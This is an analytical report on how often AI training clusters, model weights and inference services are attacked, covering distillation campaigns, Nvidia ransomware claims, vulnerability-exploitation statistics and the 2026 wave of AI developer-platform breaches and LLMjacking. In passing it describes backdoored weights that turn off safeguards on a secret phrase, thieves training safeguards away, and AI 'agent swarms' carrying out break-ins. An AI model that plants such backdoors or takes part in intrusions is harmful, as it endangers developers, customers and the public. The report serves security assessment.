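# How likely are cyberattacks on AI training, model weights and inference services?

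## Attacks on AI systems and what a base rate measures

Cyberattacks on AI systems are attempts to break into, copy, damage or misuse the computers and files that companies use to train and run AI models. Attackers range from petty criminals who want free computing power to governments that want a rival's best model. A base rate is how often an event, such as one of these attacks, happens in a defined group over a defined period, before considering the details of any one company. Researchers can estimate the rate of common attacks, such as the theft of access keys, largely by counting them. There is very little in the public record to count for thefts of a leading company's model, and the rate depends heavily on how theft is defined.

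### Clusters, weights and services

An AI cluster is a group of linked processors, with storage and scheduling software that supply them with data and jobs. Companies use clusters to train models and, later, to run them. The first stage of training, which uses the most computing power, takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts. The training software feeds the model enormous numbers of examples and, whenever the output is wrong, adjusts a long list of numbers to make the next output slightly better.

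Those numbers are the model weights. There are billions of them, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. RAND, an American research organisation, estimates in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) take up terabytes of storage. A company pays for chips, data and engineers to produce them, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes them as the end product of an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars.

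Running a finished model is cheap by comparison. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. To run the model, someone who has the weights also needs that computing power and the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together. They may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

An inference service runs customers' questions through a model and sends back the answers, usually over a web page or an API (a channel that other programs use to send requests). Customers don't have access to the model's weights.

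During training, a model's weights are spread across the memory of the cluster's processors, and the software regularly saves a copy, called a checkpoint, to storage so that a crash does not lose the whole run. After training, the finished weights stay in storage, and every machine that serves the model loads a copy into its own memory. Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI’s intelligence* cites RAND's list of five settings that need protection: training, research, internal use, the public API, and installations on a customer's premises.

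Model weights are harder to guard during inference than during training. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in a processor's memory, notes that training tends to run on purpose-built clusters under tight control. Inference runs on rented chips and in shared data centres across several regions, and the same weights stay in place through millions of requests. Someone could therefore copy a model from more places once training ends.

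### What attackers do to them

An attacker can steal something, tamper with it, interrupt it, or use it without permission, and a single break-in can involve several of these. Fireworks AI, which runs AI infrastructure for other firms, had two break-ins in October 2026. Greig reports that intruders took billing details and access secrets in one. In the other, they reached development machines, ran their own workload there and accessed datasets (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). At NEAR AI, which also runs models for customers, an attacker used a flaw in the open-source program SGLang to run code on an inference server (The Block, 2026, *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach*).

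The most ordinary offence is LLMjacking, in which someone uses stolen keys or an unprotected server to run AI models at the owner's expense. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes hijackers who wanted to use a model to plan further break-ins.

The table sets the three assets against the four harms. Entries without a company's name are illustrations.

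| Asset | Theft | Tampering | Interruption | Unauthorised use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Intruders get at datasets on development machines (Fireworks AI) | Someone plants false examples in the training data, and the finished model misbehaves | Ransomware locks the cluster and halts a run | Intruders run their own workload on a company's machines (Fireworks AI) |
| Model weights | Someone copies the weight files to an outside computer | Someone edits the stored file so that a secret phrase turns off the safeguards | An intruder deletes the checkpoints | No separate case: it takes either a stolen copy or access to the service |
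| Inference service | An intruder downloads users' account details (NEAR AI) | An intruder changes the answers that users receive | A flood of junk requests keeps customers out | LLMjacking |

Most published work covers only a few of these cells. RAND's study of 38 attack methods covers theft of weights but not tampering or interruption, so its findings are of little help in estimating the chance of sabotage. Some valuable assets do not fit the table at all, such as the know-how behind good models, which is the subject of RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). An engineer can give away this know-how in a brief conversation, which a count of stolen files would miss.

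### Distillation copies abilities, not weights

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Disputes arise when a competitor distills a company's model without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Three US agencies (CISA, the NSA and the FBI) named the same companies and three others in a joint advisory in September 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

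These campaigns all used the models' normal interfaces. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each treated such campaigns as a breach of their terms of service, which makes them contract violations. OpenAI made a similar distinction in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes a later campaign whose operators had broken no encryption and compromised no database. The operators end up with a different model that has its own weights and some of the original's skills. It may well lack the original's safeguards, which is the main worry in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, so the practical danger can resemble that of a theft even though the original weights never leave the developer's systems.

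Sources classify distillation differently. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, lists it as a separate route from industrial espionage, while RAND includes "mimicry" of the weights and so counts distillation among its 38 attack vectors. Either choice is reasonable, but counting "model thefts" under RAND's broader heading gives a far larger total than counting only copied weight files. It is also hard to define a single distillation event. Anthropic's case could be counted as three campaigns, 24,000 accounts or 16 million exchanges. Distillation does not copy the weight files, so it does not count as weight theft below.

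### Events divided by exposure

A base rate is a fraction:

base rate = number of events ÷ exposure

Exposure is the amount of time and territory in which the event could have happened. The usual unit here is the organisation-year, which is one organisation observed for one year. Five companies watched for four years make 20 organisation-years. The reference class is the group in which both the events and the exposure are counted.

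Calculating a base rate requires choosing what to count in the numerator and the denominator, and those choices can affect the result more than the data do. Suppose somebody has watched the whole industry of 2,000 AI companies, including five frontier developers, for four years. The counts below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Event | Five frontier developers (20 organisation-years) | 2,000 AI companies (8,000 organisation-years) |
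|---|---|---|
| Any intrusion | 10 events: 50 per 100 organisation-years | 400 events: 5 per 100 |
| An intrusion that reaches weights | 2 events: 10 per 100 | 40 events: 0.5 per 100 |
| Weights copied out | 0 events: 0 per 100 | 4 events: 0.05 per 100 |

Two honest analysts could use the same four years to estimate how often attackers get into AI companies, and one could answer "once every two years per company" while the other answers "weights leave one company in 2,000 each year". These rates differ by a factor of a thousand because they count different events in different groups. Headlines often omit both the event and the group.

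The zero in the bottom row would be likely even if the true risk were 2% a year for each frontier developer. The chance of no thefts in 20 organisation-years would then be about two in three (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). The wide group has enough events to estimate a rate, but most of its members are small firms whose weights no government would want to steal. This is a common problem with reference classes, because few companies closely resemble the one in question and widening the group to get more data mostly adds companies unlike it.

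An organisation-year is also a crude unit, because it gives a start-up with one rented server the same weight as a company with copies of its model in a dozen data centres. And the rate of intrusions differs from the probability that a company suffers one. Fifty intrusions per 100 organisation-years could mean that half the companies suffer one each year, or that a few companies suffer most of them.

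RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The clearer of RAND's cases is Meta's first Llama model. In *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND study, says Meta was giving the model to almost anyone who asked and planned to release it anyway. Whether the count is zero or one depends on whether a leak like that is a theft.

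All these counts cover only the attacks that somebody noticed and made public. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never been made public.

### Four stages between a weakness and a disaster

Reports about AI security often move from one of these statements to another as if they meant the same thing:

1. A weakness exists.
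2. Somebody attempts an attack.
3. The attack succeeds.
4. Serious harm follows.

A weakness can sit in a system for years without anyone exploiting it. The SGLang flaw existed before anyone used it against NEAR AI. Nevo calls the software around machine learning "shockingly insecure", and he may well be right, but his claim is about how common weaknesses are, not how often attackers exploit them.

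Attempts far outnumber successes. The security firm Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service and logged more than 127,000 outside requests, according to Help Net Security. Most were scans, probes for exposed settings files and attempts to use stolen keys. The count is evidence that people are looking for open AI servers, but it doesn't measure how often they find a valuable one, because the decoy was set up to be found.

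Whether an attack succeeded depends on what the attacker was after. The intruder at NEAR AI ran code on a server and downloaded the account details of about 100 users. This counts as a success in a table of intrusions but does not appear in a table of weight thefts.

Even expert estimates can combine different stages of an attack. RAND asked specialists to score each attack vector from 1 to 5 for attackers of different strength. Each score combines whether the target has the weakness, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker is willing to go ahead. The score also describes a single operation against an average technology company with only basic defences. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even when other steps remain. A high score for password theft, for example, therefore does not mean a high yearly chance that a frontier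 developer loses its model. Converting the score into a yearly probability would require knowing how many operations take place in a year, how much better the target's defences are than average, and how often attackers complete the remaining steps.

If a group of companies faces 200 serious attempts a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending with the weights copied out, and a copied model has a 1 in 4 chance of leading to serious harm (all three numbers are invented), multiplying these gives 0.005 disasters a year, or one every 200 years. If the attempts come from a capable state and the chance of success is 1 in 100, the result is one every two years. It is therefore a mistake to count all attempts together, because a hundred thousand automated scans may carry less risk than one patient operation by an intelligence service.

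The last link, from theft to harm, is weaker than people tend to assume. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a useful blog post that Banerjee describes as hasty, considers what a thief could do with a frontier model. Selling public access would probably be unprofitable, because the original developer has more chips and lower costs. The weights also reveal little about how the developer built the model. But the thief could train away the safeguards and use the model for weapons work or mass surveillance, or steal an unreleased model that speeds up their own AI research.

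### Why a small yearly chance can matter

Small chances add up across companies and years. In the Rodriguez and Harris interview, Nevo gives the example of a company where 50 people can read the full weights and the chief executive is 98% sure that each one won't leak them. The chance that none of them does is 0.98 to the power of 50, or a little over a third. The same calculation works for organisation-years. If each of five frontier developers runs a 2% risk of weight theft a year, ten years make 50 organisation-years, and the chance of at least one theft is about 64%. This assumes that the risks are independent and constant, which is surely false. One flaw in shared software could expose all five developers at once, and a first theft would make the others tighten their defences.

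The size of losses matters as much as their frequency. A company that suffers ten small break-ins a year at $100,000 each loses $1 million. If it also has a 1% chance each year of losing a model it values at $500 million, that risk costs it an average of $5 million a year, although in most years it loses nothing from it.

Some losses also cannot be repaired. After its breach, NEAR AI revoked the exposed keys and replaced the credentials, which made the old ones useless to whoever had them, but a company cannot revoke stolen weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that when a company deliberately publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. The same would be true of a stolen model that a thief posted online, and a copy that the thief kept private would be even harder to trace.

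The size of the loss is disputed. Banerjee argues that stolen weights are worth little if freely downloadable models are only a couple of months behind. The safety report estimated that gap at less than a year. Nevo accepts that a stolen model loses value in a commercial or national race as newer models appear, though he thinks it could still give a thief years of advantage. He is more concerned about misuse, a risk that time reduces much less, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has released a better one.

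## How threat claims are checked against evidence

The public first hears of most attacks through claims. A gang posts a company's logo on its website, a security firm publishes a report, or an academic shows that an attack works on a test machine. Before counting any of these claims towards a base rate, an analyst has to decide whether an attack happened and who the victim was.

### Five grades of claim

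The table sorts claims by who makes them, from the weakest to the strongest evidence that a particular attack took place.

| Source of the claim | What it can support | What it cannot support | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher who demonstrated the attack in a laboratory | The attack works under the conditions of the test | Anyone has used it, or will | Journals and conferences prefer new and alarming attacks |
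| An attacker or anonymous source | Somebody wants others to believe it | The attack happened, or hit the company named | Attackers want payment, fame and recruits |
| A security firm with technical evidence | Somebody did this on systems the firm could see | How common the attack is elsewhere | The firm sells protection against what it describes |
| The victim | An attack happened, and roughly what it affected | The full extent of the damage | Admitting less protects the company's customers, share price and legal position |
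| A court or public authority | Particular people did particular things | How many other attackers got away | Prosecutors pick cases they can win, and governments keep some secrets |

Laboratory demonstrations can be excellent evidence that an attack is possible, since other researchers can repeat them. They are listed first only because they are no evidence that the attack has happened in the wild. A claim becomes a confirmed incident when the victim acknowledges the attack, a court or authority establishes it, or somebody publishes forensic evidence of it.

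The parts of a claim are best graded separately. If a gang says "We broke into Nvidia and took a terabyte of chip designs", it could be right about the victim, the quantity or the kind of data and wrong about the rest. Two extortion attempts against Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies train on, show how this works.

### LAPSUS$ and Nvidia, 2022

In February 2022 an extortion group called LAPSUS$ claimed to have broken into Nvidia. The group usually stole data and threatened to publish it unless the victim paid, though according to Krebs on Security its teenage leader cared more about leaking big companies' source code than about the money.

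The first reports of the Nvidia hack mixed solid facts with doubtful claims. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Fires Back at Hackers By Encrypting 1 TB Stolen Data* repeated a claim that the hackers had stolen more than a terabyte of data and that Nvidia had then hacked them back. TweakTown's *NVIDIA hackers threaten to leak data* reported that the hackers had threatened to release a way around the cryptocurrency mining limit in Nvidia's graphics cards, and that Nvidia had admitted an attack.

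On 1 March Nvidia announced that an attacker had taken employee credentials and some proprietary information from its systems and begun leaking it online. This confirmed the victim and the kind of data stolen. Nvidia did not say how much data was taken or mention a counter-attack, so the group's claims about both remained unconfirmed. Gulf News' *Nvidia gets a 10-day 'ransomware' countdown* (2026) reports that the credentials of more than 71,000 employees were leaked. That is about three times Nvidia's workforce at the time, so the list presumably included former staff and other accounts.

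In August 2023 a London jury found that two teenagers had taken part in the group's attacks, including the one on Nvidia. It took about eighteen months for a court to confirm the group's claim, even though the attackers had advertised what they had done.

### The Gentlemen's countdown, 2026

On 18 November 2026 a ransomware group called The Gentlemen added Nvidia to the website where it names its victims. Ransomware groups steal a company's files, often lock the originals, and demand payment. The Gentlemen rents its software to other criminals, who carry out the break-ins and keep 90% of the ransom. IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA Faces Hack Claim From the Gentlemen Ransomware Gang* gives 80% as the usual share. The higher share suggests that the group is competing for recruits, so it has an interest in looking successful to them.

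The listing consisted of Nvidia's logo and stock ticker, a contact for negotiations, the words "DATA INFO – SOON" and a countdown clock with about ten days left. Matthews (2026) pointed out in *Hacking Group Says It Breached Nvidia* that the listing included no files or screenshots. Ransomware.live, a website that logs such listings, marked the entry as pending.

The news spread quickly, which made the claim look better supported than it was. The reporters were all describing the same web page, and Gulf News, IBTimes UK and Matthews all quoted the same researcher, Aras Nazarovas of Cybernews. He expected the data to be misattributed or the breach to be small. Researchers had already caught the group exaggerating attacks, naming the wrong victims and reusing old data.

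Nvidia replied on 19 November that it was investigating an incident that may have affected a third-party partner, and that it had found no indication that its own systems were affected. This is weaker than a denial, because a break-in could have gone undetected. Nvidia also came close to admitting that someone else had been breached.

The deadline passed on 28 November, apparently without a payment, according to Infobae's *Un grupo de ransomware afirma haber robado 650 GB de datos* (2026). 凤凰网's *勒索组织The Gentlemen拍卖英伟达机密数据，涉Vera、Rubin等四代AI平台* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. The group published more samples and began auctioning the data on 29 November, and a day later it claimed to have released everything. It now also claimed that it had got inside Nvidia's internal network, that Nvidia had known since 2 November, and that the two sides had started negotiating on 4 November.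 By 1 December nobody had confirmed any of this. One security researcher thought the samples looked new, but that doesn't establish whose computers they came from.

Most of the samples concerned manufacturing. They included drawings of liquid-cooling parts for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's new platform for AI data centres, as well as connector layouts, supplier requirements and records of faulty shipments. A supplier could easily have such documents. On 6 October the group had listed Jentech, a Taiwanese firm that makes cooling parts for Nvidia's AI systems, and claimed to have taken more than nine terabytes from it. On 27 October it listed FPT Software, a Vietnamese partner of Nvidia's.

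The cooling drawings would probably have turned up whether the group broke into Nvidia or only into a supplier, so they are weak evidence for either. The group also showed what it described as a screenshot of directory servers, which manage staff log-ins, at Nvidia sites in five countries. If someone authenticated the screenshot, a theft from a cooling supplier would be a much less plausible explanation. Until then, a breach at a supplier seems more likely.

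On 3 December a second group, Inc Ransom, claimed to have 650 gigabytes of Nvidia's data and gave the company 21 days to respond. It posted 25 screenshots, which referred to another Nvidia supplier, Ingrasys, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia hit by hackers*. Inc insisted its break-in was new. TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly hit by another data breach* (2026) reported that researchers suspected Inc might have repackaged The Gentlemen's files. Nvidia had not commented on the second claim when Infobae covered the story a day after the posting.

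One theft from a supplier could therefore have led to three listings, one for Jentech and two for Nvidia, the later of which was posted by Inc. An analyst who counted listings would record three attacks, including two on Nvidia, which may not have been attacked at all. Gangs also have good reason to name the most famous company they can. PC Gamer's *The same group that tried to ransom Rockstar over GTA 6* reported that hackers called ShinyHunters claimed to have taken the whole user database of GeForce Now, Nvidia's game-streaming service, but that Nvidia said the problem was limited to a partner in Armenia.

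The totals in ransomware reports have the same problem. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke the Gentlemen* (2026) counted about 332 victims on the group's website in the first five months of 2026, and Ransomware.live had logged 1,123 by the time of the Nvidia listing. Both figures count what the group posted. False and duplicate listings inflate the totals, while victims who pay quickly may never appear, so it is hard to tell whether the totals are too high or too low.

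The LAPSUS$ case is a confirmed intrusion at an AI chip company, but The Gentlemen's claim had not been confirmed by early December 2026. Neither group claimed to have taken the weights of a frontier model.

### Published flaws and exploited flaws

Many warnings about AI security describe a software weakness rather than a particular attack. There is good data on how often such weaknesses lead to attacks, because researchers give each published flaw an identifying number (a CVE) and others watch for attempts to exploit it. Attackers do not try to exploit most of these flaws.

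The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities. CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that someone has tried to exploit it in the wild, and CISA can recommend a fix or workaround. Neither a working demonstration nor a scan for vulnerable machines is enough. At the end of 2025 the catalogue held just under 1,500 flaws, about 0.5% of the roughly 300,000 published.

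The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses a looser test than CISA's catalogue and counts more flaws as exploited. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) reports recorded exploitation attempts against 12,243 of about 192,000 published flaws between mid-2016 and the end of 2022. That is 6.4%, more than ten times the catalogue's share. Most of the gap arises because EPSS draws on alerts from security firms' sensors across the internet, including alerts about failed attempts, whereas CISA checks cases one by one and enters those that agencies can act on.

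EPSS estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. Its designers describe each flaw by its age, its vendor, the type of mistake, whether anyone has published working attack code, and how much people are discussing it. They match these descriptions to sensor records of which flaws attackers tried to exploit in the following 30 days. A machine-learning model made of many small decision trees learns which features tend to come before exploitation, then scores every published flaw each day. If the scores are well calibrated, then over the next 30 days attackers will try to exploit about ten of every hundred flaws with a score of 10%.

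FIRST, the association of security teams that runs EPSS, tested the scores on 139,473 flaws in October 2023. Over the next 30 days, its partners saw 3,852 of them (2.8%) exploited. The table compares two ways of choosing which flaws to fix. The first uses CVSS, a standard rating of how severe a flaw would be if someone exploited it.

| Rule | Share of flaws to fix | Share of exploited flaws this catches | Share of the fixed flaws that attackers exploited |
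|---|---|---|---|
| Fix everything with a CVSS severity of 7 or more | 57% | 82% | 4% |
| Fix everything with an EPSS score of 10% or more | 2.7% | 63% | 65% |

Under the severity rule, 96% of repairs went to flaws with no observed attacks that month. Treating every serious weakness as an imminent attack has roughly the same result. The rule did catch more of the exploited flaws, though, so a company guarding something irreplaceable might reasonably accept the extra work.

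An EPSS score of 5% means a 5% chance that the sensors will see an attempt to exploit the flaw somewhere in the world within a month. It isn't a company's own risk, since the company may not even run the software. If a cluster runs ten programs with separate flaws at 5% each, and the flaws are independent, the chance that attackers somewhere try to exploit at least one of them within the month is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). Such an attempt is only the first step towards a break-in at that cluster.

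CISA's catalogue lists flaws in some software for building and running AI systems. In May 2025 the agency added a flaw in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI applications, that let outsiders run code on the server without logging in. AI clusters also depend on ordinary software with a longer record of attacks. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of these machines, has several entries in the catalogue.

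If a specialised program is missing from the catalogue, that is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a common office product, because fewer sensors monitor cluster schedulers and inference servers. Attacks that no sensor detects also never enter the training data for EPSS. Oligo Security reported in 2024 that attackers had been exploiting a weakness in Ray, a program that spreads AI jobs across many machines. Several flaw databases had left the weakness out because Ray's maker disputed that it was a flaw. Neither the catalogue nor EPSS covers flaws that an attacker has found and kept secret, which are the kind an intelligence service would most like to use.

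### Laboratory attacks and real attackers

Researchers in adversarial machine learning study attacks on the models themselves. In the classic example, an attacker changes an image too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make the model misidentify it. The attacker calculates the change using the model's gradients, which measure how each small change to the input would alter the output.

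*"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) examined phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector and found that the criminals had used simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo. Because these tricks worked, criminals didn't need the elaborate methods in the research literature, and they rarely had the knowledge of the model that many of those methods require.

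*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025), a more recent survey, still draws heavily on laboratory work. Of the 93 threats to machine-learning systems it collected, 55 (nearly 60%) came from research papers, 26 from ATLAS (a public database of attacks on AI) and 12 from the AI Incident Database. ATLAS itself includes researchers' exercises as well as real incidents. The survey calls gradient-based attacks and automated jailbreaks "dominant", but this mainly reflects what researchers write about. Its categories should also be treated with some care, because it used a language model to sort over 300 articles and it lists GPT-2, a text model of a different design, among convolutional neural networks.

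Foundjem and colleagues' findings about software are closer to what attackers have done since. They found that the most frequent flaws in machine learning code were ordinary ones: ways to crash a program, failures to check input and errors in handling memory. The attacker at NEAR AI ran code through a flaw in the server software, and LLMjackers use stolen keys, so neither had to calculate anything about the model.

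But the older finding no longer holds for every method. Researchers had studied model extraction, which works much like distillation, long before the campaigns that Anthropic described in 2026. Attackers took up this method once the models were worth copying and access was cheap, and they may take up others when the incentives change. A laboratory result can therefore be a better guide to what attackers do several years later than to what they were doing at the time.

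### Warnings that no evidence could refute

General statements about what makes a company insecure are harder to check. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) starts from the fact that breaking into a system shows it is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because a system that has survived so far may still be broken by an attack nobody has thought of.

The claim that any frontier developer is insecure unless it keeps its weights on machines cut off from the internet may well be true, but no event could show it to be false. Refuting it would require finding a secure developer that lacks such machines. A theft from a developer without them would support the claim, and if no theft has been reported, the person making the claim can always answer that it hasn't happened yet or that nobody noticed.

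Herley drew two practical consequences from this. First, the list of defences only grows, because companies have reason to add defences when new attacks appear but never observe anything that would justify dropping one. Second, when each defence rests on a claim of this sort, the defences can be ranked only by comparing people's assumptions.

His argument doesn't apply to every warning. The claim that a particular server lets strangers run code, for example, is easy to check and could easily be wrong. A general claim is also testable if it predicts a difference in outcomes, such as that developers with isolated machines will suffer fewer weight thefts over the next five years than developers without them. But weight theft is rare, and the handful of frontier developers would provide too little data to test that prediction. Analysts can instead test something easier to observe, such as whether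 hired testers manage to reach the weights, though a defence that stops the testers may not stop a foreign intelligence service.

### A few answers can dominate a loss survey

Surveys may help make up for the shortage of public reports, since companies may disclose anonymously what they wouldn't tell a newspaper. But survey estimates of financial losses can be badly wrong, as *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) showed. Most people lose nothing to cybercrime and a few lose a lot, so the estimate depends on a handful of unverified answers. In the paper's example, one person in a survey of 1,000 who reports a loss of $50,000 adds $10 billion to the estimate for a country of 200 million adults.

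The same thing would happen in a survey of AI companies. Suppose a researcher asks 200 of the 2,000 companies in an industry how much they lost to attacks last year (all numbers are invented). No money was lost at 190 of them, nine lost $20,000 each, and one reports a loss of $30 million.

| Treatment of the largest answer | Average loss per company | Estimate for 2,000 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Accept it | $150,900 | $302 million |
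| Correct it to $3 million, because someone typed an extra zero | $15,900 | $32 million |
| Leave it out | about $900 | $1.8 million |

More than 99% of the first estimate comes from one form. Deleting the largest answer wouldn't solve the problem, because large losses do happen and may account for most of the harm. Errors don't cancel out either, because nobody can report a loss below zero to balance one overstated by $27 million.

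Questions about how often attacks happen are less sensitive to a single answer. In this survey 5% of companies reported an attack, and without the largest answer the figure would be 4.5%. But for very rare events even a yes-or-no question can mislead. If no company has lost its model weights, but one respondent in a hundred misreads the question or counts a leaked password as a stolen model, the survey will show a 1% rate of weight theft. Even if the real rate were one in a thousand, false reports of theft would outnumber true ones.

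### Attacks that leave few traces

This caution lowers estimates by discarding weak claims. A good objection is that the attackers who matter most for model weights have strong reasons to keep quiet. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner notices nothing missing. An intelligence service gains nothing by boasting about the theft, and a company that discovers it may prefer to tell only the government. On this view, the lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that few have happened.

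A lack of reported incidents is stronger evidence that attacks are uncommon for some types of attack than for others. It is decent evidence for extortion and LLMjacking, because extortionists have to contact their victims to get paid and LLMjackers run up charges that someone eventually notices. For quiet copying of model weights by a state, the strength of the evidence depends on how likely the theft is to be detected and disclosed. Years without reports would be reassuring if nine in ten such thefts came to light, but would mean very little if only one in fifty did.

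The reply can also become the kind of claim Herley warned about if its supporters treat a lack of reported thefts as consistent with any number of actual thefts. They can avoid this by naming the evidence they would expect to emerge eventually, such as an indictment, a defector's account, an old server log, or a rival's model that behaves exactly like the stolen one. The experts RAND interviewed were in a position to know about undisclosed state attacks, but outsiders cannot check their statements, which don't show how many of those attacks targeted AI companies.

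## Reported attacks on inference services and AI cloud platforms

Thefts of access keys and processor time are the most common publicly reported attacks on AI systems. But the public record is patchy, and much of the best evidence comes from a few weeks in October and November 2026.

### The wave of October and November 2026

Programmers use AI developer platforms to build, test or host applications that use AI models. Customers often store passwords and keys there as environment variables, which are settings a program reads when it starts. Someone who breaks into one platform can therefore collect many companies' keys.

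Read and McCarthy (2026), of the cloud security firm Wiz, listed nine platforms that had disclosed incidents by 30 October in *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*. Wiz later added Nvidia's Brev, Trigger.dev, Chainstack, kernel.sh and Blacksmith, bringing the count to 14 by 5 November, according to Infobae. The total varies slightly by source, as *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) includes WorkOS, which is not among Wiz's 14. Wiz also noted unconfirmed social media reports of an attack on RunPod.

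The companies disclosed these incidents themselves. Most said little about how the intruders got in, and those that did gave different explanations.

| Platform | Date | Company's account of the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI | 6 October | Access to credentials |
| Zeabur | 14 October | Access to credentials |
| Lightning AI | 15 October | Access to credentials |
| OpenCode | 16–17 October | A "legacy system" |
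| Railway | 20 October | Intruders gained extra privileges in the systems that build customers' software |
| Warp | 23 October | An outside supplier |
| Brev | 4–20 October | None given |

The public reports agree that the intruders searched for environment variables, especially keys to AI models. This shared target is only weak evidence of a common attacker, because any thief who knows that AI keys sell well would look for them too. Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp all reported signs of an "agent swarm", meaning many AI programs working on the break-in together, but several groups could be using similar tools. Wiz found no flaw that all the platforms shared, and it had too little evidence to blame one group.

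Some of the breaches may have led to others. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, said that keys stolen from Fireworks had helped attackers reach Cursor, a coding tool whose extension store then distributed a malicious add-on. He called this account preliminary, and neither Fireworks nor Cursor has confirmed the connection. Cursor said no more than 5,000 users were affected.

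The damage varied widely. Zeabur announced that it would close because of its breach. After Wiz alerted it on 30 October, Northflank told customers to assume that intruders had all their environment variables and to replace every credential. A platform can therefore be unaware of a serious breach until an outsider reports it.

The information exposed at Brev, where developers rent machines for AI work, included SSH keys, which customers use to log in to those machines remotely. Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys* reports that Nvidia replaced the keys and found no evidence of misuse. Nvidia did not say whether the intruders had reached customers' data or workloads. Anyone holding the keys might have been able to take over a customer's machine, depending on its other protections. This incident is confirmed, unlike the ransomware gangs' claims against Nvidia,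 but its severity is unknown.

### What thieves did with two stolen keys

Wiz tracked two companies' keys after thieves stole them from one of the platforms. Both keys gave access to Amazon Bedrock, which rents out models from many developers. Wiz was able to connect the keys to the platform's breach because the platform's own machines had previously used both heavily.

Within 30 minutes of the reported theft, somebody sent a single request with each key from a home internet address, as part of a one-minute sweep that tested keys from several organisations. The request failed with Claude Fable 5.1, then succeeded with Claude Opus 5.5. For some days afterwards, before heavy use began, the same small program sent between 14 and 120 requests a day with each key, apparently to check that it still worked.

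| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before heavy use | 4 days | 7 days |
| Length of heavy use | 30 hours | 13 hours |
| Requests | About 800,000 | About 1.7 million |
| Successful requests | About 90% | More than 1 million |

The two cases together cost more than $100,000 at list prices, or roughly six cents per successful request. Case A ended when someone fixed the problem with the key. The key in Case B had usage restrictions but still turned up in what looked like a pool of stolen access for resale.

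The delay gave the victims a chance to avoid most of the bill by replacing their keys. Fireworks warned its customers that deleting a key from a platform does not cancel it. The customer has to revoke the key with the company that issued it.

A count of breached platforms is therefore a poor guide to the number of victims. The one-minute sweep tested keys from multiple organisations, and Wiz has described what happened to two of those organisations. Other customers may have paid a smaller bill without connecting it to the platform's breach.

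### How common is LLMjacking?

Sysdig, another cloud security firm, dates the first published cases of LLMjacking to mid-2024. By 2026 the thieves had an organised market. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports findings by Google's threat intelligence group and Mandiant, Google's incident response business, that some criminals break into companies while others pool the stolen access and sell subscriptions to it. One service, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for access that would legitimately cost $100 to $250. Google thinks Jet Night can profit at that price only by using stolen keys.

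Mandiant investigated several LLMjacking incidents in 2026, at companies in finance, retail, technology and transport, with bills of up to $1 million. A thief supplying Jet Night made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours and left the victim owing nearly $1 million. That is almost $2 a request, about thirty times the average in Wiz's two cases, so the number of requests is a poor guide to the loss. Longer questions and more expensive models could account for the difference.

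The large cases are probably not typical, because companies call in incident response firms such as Mandiant for serious breaches, not small losses. After the OpenCode breach, users reported charges from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026). Those reports are unverified, but small losses like these could easily outnumber the large ones.

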